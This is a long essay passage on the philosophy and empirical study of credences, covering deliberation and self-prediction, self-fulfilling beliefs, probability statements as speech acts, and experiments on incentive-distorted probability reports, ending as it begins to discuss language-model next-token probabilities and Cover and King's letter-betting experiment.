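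Spohn and the American philosopher Isaac Levi concluded that people should not assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. Levi's slogan for this is that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) first supposes that credences are betting rates. Anna must then be certain that she will go to the concert. But Levi holds that if she is certain she won't swim, swimming is not an option she can deliberate about, leaving only the concert. Similar reasoning removes every inferior option from every decision, so the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this, Levi denies that people who are deliberating should have such credences.

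Levi thinks it would be useless for Anna to have some other sort of credence about her choice, though he does not claim it would be incoherent. Spohn agrees that it would be useless, because Anna only has to compare 10 with 6, and the probability that she will choose the concert does not affect that comparison.

### Whether Anna can predict her choice

Rabinowicz points out that buying a ticket on the swim is not the same as swimming. Suppose Anna considers the ticket that pays 15 and costs 10, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she would go through with the swim and a 20 per cent chance that she would weaken and go to the concert. In the second case she would enjoy the concert, worth 10, but lose the 10 she paid. Buying the ticket is therefore worth

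0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.8

which is less than the 10 she would get by refusing it and going to the concert. She should buy only if she is at least 91 per cent confident that she would then swim. Her confidence about her own conduct does affect what she will pay, though this is confidence about what she would do if she bought the ticket.

Rabinowicz also considers a version of the argument in which Anna need not be certain what she would do. Being offered a ticket makes her more likely to swim, so her credence before the offer cannot be her betting rate. He thinks this version proves too much. A ticket on whether she swims on a given day next month would also give her a reason to swim then, so she could have no credences about her future actions either. Levi, at least, does not want to claim that. For the future swim, one could suppose that she would forget the ticket as soon as she bought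 it, so that it could not influence her. But she has no time to forget a bet on a choice she is making now. Rabinowicz accepts that Anna has no betting rate for the concert or the swim while she is deciding. He concludes that credences are not always betting rates, and that she may still have a credence.

Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that could in principle reveal Anna's credence that she will go to the concert. She commits herself to trading, at a given price, a ticket that pays a prize if she goes. She doesn't know whether she will have to buy or sell it, so the commitment gives her no reason to go or stay away. Suppose the prize is 10 and she is 80 per cent confident of going. At a price of 8 she expects to break even on either side. At 7 she would expect to gain 1 as a buyer and lose 1 as a seller. If she judges each commitment by its worse side, she will accept only the price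 of 8, which matches her credence. Like de Finetti's bookmaker scheme, the arrangement fails if she can guess which side she will be on, and Rabinowicz admits that people can usually guess a little.

Levi replies that Rabinowicz has changed the problem. When her brother offers a ticket, Anna has four options, because she can combine either evening with buying or refusing. If buying the ticket and swimming is really one of her options, she will do both if she chooses to, so there is no 20 per cent chance that she will weaken. If there is such a chance, she cannot yet decide whether she will swim, and she can predict it as she would the weather. Rabinowicz compares Anna to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to pull out and accelerate, but not to accelerate if there is any doubt about pulling out. In Levi's view, a motorist with that doubt is predicting whether the car will pull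 out, not deciding whether to do it.

Levi replies that in this setting a betting rate, if there is one, "does not reveal a degree of belief", and that his argument was always conditional on equating the two. He and his critics therefore agree that Anna's price for the concert ticket reflects what she wants. They disagree about whether she also has a credence that the price doesn't reflect. Levi's calculation cannot settle this, because someone who thinks credences are distinct from betting rates can accept every number in the table.

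The philosopher James Joyce takes this position. He grants that wagers cannot elicit such credences in the usual way, but thinks this shows "only that they are difficult to measure" (quoted in Liu and Price 2019, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*). Hájek argues that people do have them. A diner hesitating over the wine is surely more confident of ordering red than of ordering red and then port, and more confident of either than of ordering a shot of petrol. Denying such credences also has odd consequences. If Hájek is deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he could have no credence about whether she will worry. He also argues, against Levi, that rational people need not be certain that they will choose rationally. Even if they were, they might need time to work out which option is best, and until then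 they could not rule the others out.

Credences about one's own choices are sometimes useful, however. Rabinowicz's example is Death in Damascus, a story in which a traveller believes that Death will be waiting in whichever of two cities a reliable prediction names as the traveller's destination. The more the traveller leans towards either city, the more likely it seems that Death is there, and the better the other city looks. It is hard to describe this wavering without mentioning the traveller's confidence about where they will go. Still, Joyce agrees with Levi that "I will probably do this, so I should" is bad reasoning.

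Liu and Price think that the disagreement between Levi and Joyce is mostly about words. On Joyce's account, an intention is partly a belief that makes itself true. As the concert starts to look better to Anna, she becomes more confident that she will choose it, and her growing confidence is evidence that she will. Ramsey would have called the same state an intention, not a belief. In a 1929 note, he wrote that whether one will perform an act one is considering is not "an intellectual problem", since one can make it true that one will and doesn't need to find out.

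But Liu and Price think there is some truth in the slogan. In *Heart of DARCness* (2019) they imagine a guest whose landlady asks every morning whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. After a week of his failed predictions, she sarcastically changes the second question to whether he expects to order it today. Normally, he can answer that only by deciding what to order, whereas the landlady can predict his order from his habits. They also argue that a temporary gap in someone's credences is nothing to worry about. Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she may have no settled credence from when she starts pacing the garden, thinking about new evidence, until she comes in for tea.

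This fits toast better than it fits resolutions that people often break. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova borrows an example from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which someone who has kept about 30 per cent of their past exercise resolutions is deciding whether to run a marathon. Another person can run only by winning a place in a lottery, and has a 30 per cent chance of getting one. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first runner can decide whether to keep training, while the second has no control over the lottery. If the first runner treats the 30 per cent as fixed, they overlook their own control over the outcome, but if they ignore it, they may fail to prepare for the difficulty, like a smoker who tries to quit during a stressful month with nobody to help. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out.

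This seems a better conclusion than Levi's. Anna can have a credence about what she will choose and use it in planning, although she cannot infer it from the price she would pay for a bet on that choice. If she says she will probably go to the concert, she may be predicting her choice from past evenings or announcing which way she is leaning, and she may not know which she is doing.

### The jumper

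For Tom and Anna, the bet changes the event, but confidence alone can also change an event. Rabinowicz and Eriksson mention a learner who drives well in a test because he is confident and therefore calm. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a more extreme case. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his credence that he will. If he is 30 per cent confident, his chance is 30 per cent. What should his credence be?

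Any credence would match his chance, so none of them seems mistaken. But they differ in how close they can expect to come to the truth, which de Finetti's squared penalty measures. With a credence of x, Bob has a chance x of succeeding, for a penalty of (1 − x)², and a chance 1 − x of falling, for a penalty of x². His expected penalty is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x)

This is 0.25 if x is 0.5 and 0 if x is 0 or 1. Anna's announcement did not affect the chance of rain, but Bob's chance of success changes with his credence. If he could pick a credence as Anna picked a card, and cared only about accuracy, he would become certain of success or certain of falling, with no preference between the two.

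Many philosophers assess credences as if they were options, applying the rules of decision theory with accuracy in place of money. Anna's brother was sure to get a larger penalty than necessary because his two numbers added up to 1.2. These philosophers take results like this to show that credences should obey the laws of probability. This causes no trouble with rain, which does not depend on what anyone believes. Greaves asked what happens when a person's beliefs affect the facts they are about.

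In the hardest case, Emily can see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a one-half chance of coming out. If she is certain that there is not, all ten will come out.

Suppose Emily is certain of the child she sees on the grass and has a credence of 0.5 that each of the other ten will appear. Her penalty is zero for the child on the grass and 0.25 for each of the others, or 2.5 in total. If she were instead certain that the grass was empty and that all ten would come out, her penalty would be 1 for the child on the grass and zero for the others. If Emily chose her credences for their accuracy, she would therefore disbelieve what she plainly sees. That seems irrational, even though she would be right about more children. Greaves tried several ways of applying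 decision theory to beliefs and found none that gave the intuitively right answer in every such case. She took this to support the view that rational belief is not a matter of getting the best results, even if accuracy is the only result that counts.

Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein reply that credences and acts should meet different standards, because credences should fit the world and acts should change it. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated a similar difference with a man buying groceries from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, he has bought the wrong thing. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in his record, and he cannot correct it by putting butter in the man's basket. Emily would do something similar if she gave up a true belief so that the other children would behave more predictably.

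Konek and Levinstein therefore assess a set of credences by how well it fits the world, without giving it credit for changes that adopting it would cause. Suppose Emily believes what she sees and considers becoming certain instead that the grass is empty and that all ten children will come out. They hold fixed the one-half chance that each child will come out. Certainty that the grass is empty would then carry a penalty of 1, and certainty that a given child will come out would carry an expected penalty of 0.5, or 5 for all ten. The total of 6 is worse than her present penalty of 2.5, so she has no reason to change her mind.

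This test does not always settle which credences someone should have. If Emily were already certain that the grass was empty and that the ten would come out, her credences would also pass, because she would expect a penalty of zero. But they would conflict with her evidence, since she can see a child. Any credence Bob might have also passes. If he is 30 per cent confident and holds his chance fixed at 0.3, then 0.3 has the lowest expected penalty, and if he is 90 per cent confident, 0.9 does. Unlike Emily, he has no evidence that favours one credence over another, because his chance will be whatever his credence is.

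The reply also means that maximising expected utility needs a different justification when applied to credences. The rule is appealing for acts because people care about what their acts bring about, but on this reply, what a credence brings about does not count. Konek and Levinstein look for a justification in the idea that credences should fit the world. This seems right, since it explains why Emily should not disbelieve what she sees and why Tom cannot make himself sleep tonight by naming a higher price.

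Bob still has a strong practical reason to be more confident, since going from 0.3 to 0.9 would triple his chance of surviving the jump. Even if nobody can simply decide to be more confident, he could listen to a coach or think about jumps he has made before. Doing so would be an act, and its results would make it a sensible one. If it worked, his credence would be 0.9 and would match his chance of surviving, which would also be 0.9. Like Anna's intention to go to the concert, his confidence would help to make itself true, but by steadying his nerves rather than by settling what to do. He could be 90 per cent confident of clearing the gap if he jumped and still decide to walk round.

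## The weather forecaster who says 70 per cent: when a statement is an act

Unlike Bob's confidence, which affects whether he clears the gap, a weather forecaster's confidence doesn't affect whether it rains. Suppose Ruth presents the weather on local television. She has studied the charts and is 70 per cent confident that it will rain in her city tomorrow, so she tells her viewers, "There's a 70 per cent chance of rain." She hasn't bet on the weather or picked a card from a menu, and nobody scores her forecasts. So if her statement is an act, it must be because of what it is to state something.

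### Forecasting and betting as speech acts

Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker can perform with one sentence. Ruth's locutionary act is to utter words with a certain meaning. Her illocutionary act is what she does in uttering them, which here is to make a forecast. Her perlocutionary act is what she brings about by uttering them, such as getting Anna to take an umbrella. Ruth has made a forecast even if nobody takes an umbrella. Philosophers usually use "speech act" to mean the illocutionary kind.

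Austin also studied how such acts go wrong. If a man who already has a wife says "I do" at a second wedding, he does not become married to the second woman. But someone who says "I promise to pay" with no intention of paying has still promised, which is why the other person can complain. An insincere forecast is like the insincere promise. If Ruth thinks the chance of rain is 40 per cent but says 70, she has still forecast 70 per cent, and her viewers can hold her to it.

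At the end of *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin sorted verbs by the kind of act they name. He put "estimate" with the verbs for giving a finding, as a jury or an umpire does, and "bet" with the verbs for committing oneself to do something, such as "promise". He thought the classes overlapped, but the distinction fits Ruth's forecast well. Unlike a gambler, who can bet without any grounds but must pay the stake if the bet loses, Ruth should have good grounds for the number she gives her viewers, and she doesn't have to pay anyone if the day is dry.

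### Toulmin on "probably"

In the paper "Other Minds", Austin compared "I know" with "I promise". Someone who says "I know it will rain" gives others their word that it will, so others can rely on it. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin extended the comparison to "probably" in his 1950 paper "Probability", which later became a chapter of *The Uses of Argument* (updated edition 2003). Toulmin held that people who say "It will probably rain" commit themselves to the prediction "guardedly", and put their authority behind it with the same reservation.

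According to Botting (2018), in *Toulmin's modal qualifiers*, Toulmin takes the content of Ruth's sentence to be simply that it will rain. The word "probably" contributes to the force of the assertion by showing how firmly she stands behind it. On the usual view, the content would instead be that rain has a certain probability.

Toulmin opens the chapter with a boy called Harry, who was so afraid of saying something false that he added "perhaps" to everything. When his mother called out to ask if it was him, he answered, "Yes, Mama—perhaps." His answer is funny because he has no reason to hedge about who he is.

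The account explains why it is odd to say "It will probably rain, but it won't", since the speaker would be backing rain and denying it at once. It also explains how we judge forecasts afterwards. A dry day would show that Ruth was wrong if she had said flatly that it would rain, but it does not show that she spoke improperly if she said that it would probably rain. To show that, a critic would have to look at the evidence she had.

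Toulmin comes closer than Ramsey or de Finetti to making a probability statement an act by definition, because he holds that the function of "probably" is to modify a speech act. His reasons don't involve bets or preferences, however, and his account doesn't imply that Ruth chose her number for its consequences.

Percentages are harder for Toulmin to explain than "probably". When Ruth says that there is a 20 per cent chance of rain, she does not commit herself to rain, even guardedly. Toulmin could reply that she is guardedly committing herself to a dry day. But a forecast of 50 per cent favours neither rain nor a dry day, and it can still be informative, as it would be in a desert town where it rains once a year.

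### Probability after "if"

A more general objection concerns sentences in which the speaker doesn't assert the part containing "probably". Suppose a headteacher planning an outdoor fair says, "If it will probably rain tomorrow, we should hire a tent." She has not asserted, even guardedly, that it will rain, and she may go on to say that it probably won't. So "probably" cannot mark a guarded assertion of rain in her sentence.

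Toulmin might say that the word means something different after "if", but then he would have trouble with a simple argument:

1. It will probably rain tomorrow.
2. If it will probably rain tomorrow, we should hire a tent.
3. So we should hire a tent.

The argument is plainly valid, but if "probably" changed its meaning between the first line and the second, it would be a play on words, like concluding that someone at the bank must be near a river. John Searle raised this difficulty in *Speech Acts* (1969) for Toulmin and for philosophers who gave similar accounts of "good", "true" and "know". He thought they had all mistaken what people typically do with a word in simple sentences for what the word means. Questions raise the same difficulty, because a viewer who asks "Is it likely to rain?" is not guardedly asserting anything.

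If "70 per cent" described Ruth's own confidence, a rival forecaster who said 40 per cent would not be disagreeing with her, any more than two people disagree when they give their own heights. Seth Yalcin pointed out a further problem with this reading in his 2007 paper *Epistemic Modals*. We can easily understand "Suppose it is raining and I'm not confident that it is," but "Suppose it is raining and it probably isn't" is much harder to understand. If the second sentence were about the speaker's confidence, it should be as easy to understand as the first.

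Yalcin's own view is a form of expressivism. "It is raining" rules out some ways the world might be. "It is probably raining" instead sets a condition on a person's opinions, which they meet by giving rain a probability above one half. A speaker who says it expresses such a state of opinion and invites others to share it, without describing anyone's psychology. The account also covers sentences with "if". Roughly, to test the headteacher's sentence against someone's opinions, we imagine adjusting those opinions just enough to make rain more likely than not, and see whether the adjusted opinions support hiring a tent. The argument is valid because "probably" sets the same condition in both of its lines.

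In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Sarah Moss argues that people can believe, assert and even know probabilistic contents. On her view, the content of Ruth's forecast is the set of all probability distributions that assign rain a probability of 0.7. Ruth can assert this content and a viewer can doubt it. Ruth can also know it if she has the right sort of grounds, although no fact about the clouds corresponds to the number.

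Contextualists such as Janice Dowell hold instead that "probably" describes what some relevant body of evidence supports. They can explain why Ruth and her rival disagree, if both are talking about the same evidence. They have more trouble with Yalcin's example, because we can easily suppose both that it is raining and that the evidence is against it.

On these later views, contrary to Toulmin's, the probability is part of what Ruth says and not just of how she says it. A viewer can wonder whether there is a 70 per cent chance of rain, or say "if there is a 70 per cent chance of rain, I'll take an umbrella", without asserting that there is. Ruth's forecast is a speech act because she asserts it, and telling her viewers that yesterday was dry would be just as much of one.

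### Whether Ruth could decide to be more confident

An umbrella company now offers Ruth £1,000 to forecast a 90 per cent chance of rain. She can say "90 per cent" that evening if she is willing to mislead her viewers. It is less clear that she could earn the money if the company instead asked her to be 90 per cent confident that it will rain.

In "Deciding to Believe" (1970), Bernard Williams argued that nobody can believe something at will, and that this is not just a fact about human psychology, like most people's inability to blush at will. He started from the idea that beliefs aim at truth, in that believing something means taking it to be true. If Ruth could believe at will, she could acquire a belief whether or not it was true, and she would know that she had this power. After using it, she would have to see the new belief as representing how things are. But if she were fully aware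 of what she had done, she would also know that she had acquired it regardless of how things are. Williams thought that nobody could hold both thoughts about one belief in full consciousness. So Ruth could never recognise any particular belief as one she had acquired at will, and he doubted that she could know she had a power she could never recognise herself using.

Jonathan Bennett replied in 1990 with a story about the people of Credam, who can acquire beliefs at will. When one of them does so, he immediately forgets it and assumes that he acquired the belief in the ordinary way. He still knows that he and his neighbours have the ability, and that some of his beliefs probably came from using it, though he cannot tell which. The story seems coherent, so Williams's last step fails. Barbara Winters had made a related objection in 1979, that a person may recognise that they first acquired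 a belief for a bad reason and keep it because they have since found good evidence. It does seem impossible to hold a belief while thinking that nothing to do with its truth supports it now.

That weaker claim is enough for Ruth's case. She is not from Credam, and she remembers the offer. If she found herself 90 per cent confident and knew that only the £1,000 had made the difference, she would have no reason to think rain was more likely than the charts had indicated, and she could hardly stay so confident. Williams was writing about plain belief, but the point also applies to degrees of belief. Bob the jumper is an exception because his chance of success would rise with his confidence, whereas Ruth's confidence has no effect on the weather.

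Carl Ginet (2001) defended a more everyday kind of deciding to believe. A driver is far from home when his wife asks whether he locked the front door. He seems to remember doing it but isn't sure. Turning back would be a nuisance, so he decides to believe that he locked it, and drives on. For Ginet, the decision consists in counting on the door being locked and not preparing for the possibility that it isn't. People certainly do this, but the driver is deciding to risk his possessions on the door being locked. That is a bet in Ramsey's broad sense, and his credence could be 85 per cent both before and after he takes it.

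Ruth could influence her credence indirectly, as Bob could by listening to a coach. If she read only the forecasts of colleagues who expect rain, she might become more confident of rain than the evidence warrants, and we could blame her for that, or for failing to look at the radar. But once she has done her reading, she does not choose how confident to be in the way she chooses what number to say.

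If statements are voluntary and credences are not, money or fear can change a forecast within seconds without changing the forecaster's opinion. Anyone who wants to know that opinion then has to ask what the forecaster might have been trying to achieve besides reporting it. But this shows only that a forecast can differ from the forecaster's opinion. A forecaster who never considers misleading anyone also speaks voluntarily, and her forecasts may follow her opinions as reliably as a thermometer follows the temperature. We need experiments and records to find out how often the consequences of a statement affect what people say.

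### Twenty per cent on the Weather Channel

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked the forecasts that The Weather Channel, an American television network, published on its website. From November 2004 to January 2006 they recorded the chance of rain it gave for the same day and each of the next nine days. They compared 169,163 forecasts for 42 places with hourly records from nearby weather stations. Each percentage covered the twelve hours from seven in the morning and was the highest hourly probability the channel estimated for that period.

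A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance, and likewise for other percentages. The channel's same-day forecasts were well calibrated from 40 to 90 per cent, but not at lower percentages. The channel gave a same-day chance of 20 per cent 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5 per cent of those occasions. The average same-day forecast was 23.2 per cent, while rain fell 18 per cent of the time. The gap was 8.6 percentage points from April to September and 2.9 in the cooler months.

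Forecasts that exaggerate the chance of rain in this way have a "wet bias". A popular explanation is that viewers punish one mistake more than the other. Suppose Ruth is 5 per cent confident that it will rain on Saturday. If she says 5 per cent and it rains, 200 angry viewers will write to her. If she says 20 per cent and it rains, only 80 will. If she says 20 per cent and it stays dry, 5 people will complain that they cancelled a picnic for nothing, and nobody will complain about a dry day after a forecast of 5 per cent. Her expected number of complaints is

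- for a forecast of 5 per cent: 0.05 × 200 = 10
- for a forecast of 20 per cent: 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 5 = 8.75

If Ruth wants fewer complaints, she should say 20 per cent, even though her credence would still be 0.05. Her viewers are in effect applying an improper scoring rule, and her forecast would then be a choice of gamble like Anna's, although nobody has given her a menu of gambles.

Nate Silver made this explanation well known in 2012. He reported that Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, thought the channel would probably have been in trouble if its rain forecasts had been unbiased. Rose, a meteorologist, had also explained the channel's procedures to Bickel and Kim, who give a different explanation for the bias. The channel's human forecasters changed a description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the percentages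 themselves. A program then made the smallest changes to the underlying figures that would fit the new description. The program counted anything up to 29 per cent as a dry forecast, and Bickel and Kim suspected that it treated all the low percentages as nearly equivalent.

The two explanations are compatible, because the people who design forecasting tools can tolerate a bias that spares them complaints. But a record of forecasts and rainfall cannot distinguish between them, and it would look the same if the forecasters sincerely overestimated small chances of rain. Bickel and Kim gathered no evidence about what anyone at the channel believed or wanted, so their figures establish that the low forecasts were misleading, but not that anyone skewed them on purpose.

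Some of the oddest numbers came from computers rather than a forecaster's judgement of the day, since people at the channel rarely intervened in forecasts more than six days ahead. For the eighth day ahead, the computers' guidance gave a 60 per cent chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50 per cent chance only 95 times. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, later attributed the earlier results to the channel's "forecasting policies and tools", and gave its avoidance of 50 per cent as an example. If avoiding 50 per cent was a policy, somebody chose it, but that person did not choose the forecast for any particular day.

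### Explaining the payment

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter can tell participants the true chance and then see what they report, which is impossible with the rainfall record. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, did this with students in Pittsburgh. Each participant saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance that the computer would select the red one, for example 8 in 10. They then stated how likely it was that the selected urn was red. The correct answer was on the screen, so anyone who understood the question knew what an honest report would be.

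The experimenters paid for the reports with a binarized scoring rule, in which the report affects the chance of winning a fixed prize rather than the size of the prize. If someone reported a chance q that the urn was red, their chance of winning $8 was 1 − (1 − q)² if it was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. Because there is only one prize, this rule should work even for people who dislike risk, unlike de Finetti's penalty in pounds.

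| Report | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance of $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

An honest report gives the best overall chance of winning, and Danz and colleagues told every participant this. They varied how much else they explained about the payment, and they counted a report as false if it differed at all from the chance shown on the screen.

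| What participants learned about the payment | False reports overall | When the chance was 50% | When it was 20, 30, 70 or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A description of the procedure without the figures | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Only that honesty gives the best chance | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

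Explaining the proper scoring rule in full therefore made reports less truthful. False reports missed the true chance by about 17 percentage points on average, and when people saw the full figures, their false reports also leaned towards 50 per cent. In another group, the experimenters left the figures out of the instructions but told people after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. The share of false reports in that group rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

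One participant explained in a questionnaire that they mostly reported 50 per cent because it gave a 75 per cent chance of the prize whichever urn it was. That is a choice in the full decision-theoretic sense, and it had little to do with the participant's opinion about the urn. The experimenters also offered 162 people the same pairs of winning chances as plain lottery tickets, without asking for a report. Most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance. When the red ticket had a 20 per cent chance of counting, about half picked a pair closer to the middle, so the payments attracted people to the centre even when nobody was stating a probability.

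These results are hard to explain as changes in credence. Seeing the payoffs gives nobody a reason to doubt that 8 in 10 means 80 per cent. Some participants may have misunderstood the task, but everyone had the same task, so this cannot account for the difference between the groups. Danz and colleagues estimate that the payments caused about 62 per cent of the false reports of chances other than 50 per cent.

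The distortion also occurred when nobody knew the right answer. In a repeat of a well-known study of gender and competition, participants in groups of four added up numbers and stated how likely they thought they were to come first. Among those who did not see the payment figures, women rated their chances 15 percentage points lower than men who had performed equally well. Among those who saw them, the gap was 4 points and could easily have been due to chance. A researcher who took the reports of those who saw the figures at face value would have concluded that the men and women were about equally confident.

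### Do people usually shade their reports?

Healy and Kagel, economists at Ohio State University, found far less misreporting in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. They asked people to answer alone and in pairs. The partners discussed each question in a chat window and had to agree on a number, so their messages often revealed what they believed before they settled on a report. In one easy question, 12 of 20 balls were red. Under the same kind of rule, 96.6 per cent of people working alone who saw the payment figures on screen correctly reported 60 per cent, compared with 92.1 per cent of those who saw no figures. On a coin toss, fewer people answered correctly with the figures (84.8 per cent) than without them (93.7 per cent).

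The chats contained little scheming. Among the 61 pairs using this rule, the readers who coded the chats found that only 8 of 671 answers departed from a stated opinion. In one, a pair estimating what percentage of students at a prestigious university would know the capital of Australia first said 90. They then entered 100 because it seemed to give them a higher chance of the prize.

Healy and Kagel also tried a rule that does reward lying. If the event happened, the chance of winning the prize equalled the number reported. If it did not, the chance was 100 per cent minus that number. For the urn with 12 red balls in 20, honestly reporting 60 per cent gives a 52 per cent chance of the prize, while claiming to be certain of red gives 60 per cent. Yet 89.8 per cent of individuals and all the pairs reported 60 per cent. Many of them may not have noticed that exaggerating would pay, since the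 experimenters had not told them. But at least one had worked it out and still agreed with a partner to report 30 per cent on another question. Healy and Kagel interpret these results as an apparent aversion to lying.

They repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with some changes. Participants typed their numbers instead of clicking on a slider, saw different pictures of the urns and took part by video call. Healy and Kagel suspect that a slider produces inexact answers and that a changing display of winning chances distracts people from the question. They warn against saying that the Pittsburgh result fails to replicate, and conclude from a further online version that such results depend on the design of the screen.

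Other follow-ups have added little new evidence so far. In *Replication Report*, Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) confirmed the pull towards the centre found in the Pittsburgh study, but only by reanalysing its data. In *Replication*, Lehmann (2025) registered a new experiment using the known odds of the UK National Lottery, but ended with 8 participants instead of the planned 140. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review many experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and argue that the most popular payment schemes discourage truthful reports. Burdea, studying online experiments, found signs that the quality of reports depends less on whether a scheme formally rewards honesty than on whether people understand the task and make an effort.

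Some people adjust a stated probability to suit the payment, and how many do so varies widely with how the experimenter presents the payment. The honest majority in Ohio matters as much for the question of whether stating a belief is an act. Those who saw that a false number would pay, but gave the true one anyway, spoke voluntarily and had an alternative. Their preference for honesty explains why they answered truthfully, but the balls in the urn determined which number was true.

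### Moves that do not fit the stated belief

If people's reports of their beliefs can be inaccurate, we might hope to learn what they believe from what they do. Some experiments record both reports and actions. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games in which two players each choose one of three moves at the same time. The players also stated how likely they thought each of their opponent's moves was. The experimenters could then check whether each player chose the best response, the move with the highest expected payoff given their stated probabilities.

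The following game is an illustration, not one of theirs. The figures are the player's payoffs. The player says the opponent will go left with probability 0.6, centre with 0.2 and right with 0.2.

| Move | Opponent left | Opponent centre | Opponent right | Expected payoff at the stated belief | Expected payoff if all three are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 20 | 60 | 70 | 38 | 50 |
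| Middle | 60 | 30 | 20 | 46 | 36.7 |
| Bottom | 10 | 50 | 50 | 26 | 36.7 |

Someone who holds the stated belief and wants a high payoff should play Middle. If they play Top, they are acting as if they had no idea what the opponent would do. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found such mismatches in almost half the games. The stated beliefs tended to reflect more thought about the opponent's strategy than the moves did, as though people saw the game differently when predicting than when choosing.

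Later studies found better but far from perfect agreement. Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found that 67.2 per cent of moves in ten simpler games were best responses to the stated beliefs. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list rates from similar studies, including 52 per cent for Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's players, or 59 per cent when they stated their beliefs before moving. Picking moves at random would give 33 per cent. In games with only two moves, the rates range from 57 to 89 per cent, but random play would give 50.

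The evidence gives no reason to trust the players' moves more than their statements, although the strictest betting view would treat the moves as showing what they really believed and the statements as mistakes. The experimenters paid for the moves, but a player may choose badly because the payoffs are complicated, while the statement reflects a moment's thought about the other person. Asking can also change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* reports that asking for beliefs with a scoring rule altered how some people played in the early rounds of a repeated game, whereas asking for a simple unpaid prediction did not.

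Wolff and Folli suggest that many people have no single number in mind. They imagine someone who bets a colleague a bottle of wine on a football match, thinking their team has a 60 per cent chance of winning. On the way home, the bettor remembers that a player is injured and lowers the estimate to 33 per cent. The estimate keeps changing over the next few days, although there is no news. In their model, people hold a range of possible probabilities and draw one from it whenever they need to speak or act.

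This could produce many mismatches without any dishonesty. Suppose a man draws his probability for rain at random from an even spread between 0.4 and 0.8, and takes an umbrella whenever it is above 0.5. Three quarters of his draws will be above 0.5. If he draws once to answer a question and again to decide about the umbrella, his answer and his decision will agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent. If his range were 0.55 to 0.65, they would always agree.

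Wolff and Folli arrived at this model only after a puzzling experiment. They had 55 people choose one of four boxes in each of 24 rounds. Participants won €7 if they chose a different box from a randomly selected participant in an earlier experiment, and also stated how likely that person was to have chosen each box. Before choosing, they saw some of the earlier choices, from none to all 360. Wolff and Folli expected people with more information to choose more consistently with their stated beliefs, but they found no such link, and only about 68 per cent of choices were consistent. The model can explain this, because information that contradicts someone's first guess can leave them less certain than before. Two further experiments tested the model. In one, participants stated their probabilities again after a seven-second pause, with no new information. Many gave different numbers, and the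 model predicted when they would. The payment gave them no reason to change their answers, so a range of possible estimates explains the changes better than strategy does. In the other experiment, participants who were more uncertain were less consistent.

If this is right, someone who reports a probability can be settling on a number as well as passing one on. After an hour with the charts, Ruth may have a narrow range for her own city, so that her forecast agrees with her decision about hanging out the washing. Asked about Lima, she might say 30 per cent and then pack as if it were 60, without lying or changing her mind. Danz and colleagues also doubt that people hold exact probabilities, and suggest that researchers ask coarser questions, such as whether the chance is above or below 30 per cent. Ruth could honestly answer many such questions about a city for which she has no exact number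 to report.

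## A language model's next-token probabilities: forecast, bet or choice

A language model computes an exact probability for every token in its vocabulary each time it runs, whereas Ruth may have no exact probability for rain in Lima. People can produce similar probabilities by betting. In 1978 the information theorists Thomas Cover and Roger King published an experiment in which people gambled on how a passage of English would continue. The formula for the gamblers' winnings is almost the same as the one developers use to train language models.

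### Betting on the next letter

Cover and King wanted to measure the entropy of English, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, that someone needs to identify the next character. Claude Shannon had earlier estimated it by asking people to guess letters and counting their guesses. As Teahan and Cleary (1996) explain in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, a correct guess shows which letter someone thinks is most likely, but not how much more likely they think it is than the others. The size of a bet can show that difference.

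Twelve people bet on 75 characters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, one character at a time, given the preceding 1,490 characters. For each character, the players divided their capital among 27 possibilities, the 26 letters and a space. They received 27 times their stake on the correct one and lost their other stakes. A player who bet the same amount on every possibility would have broken even each round.

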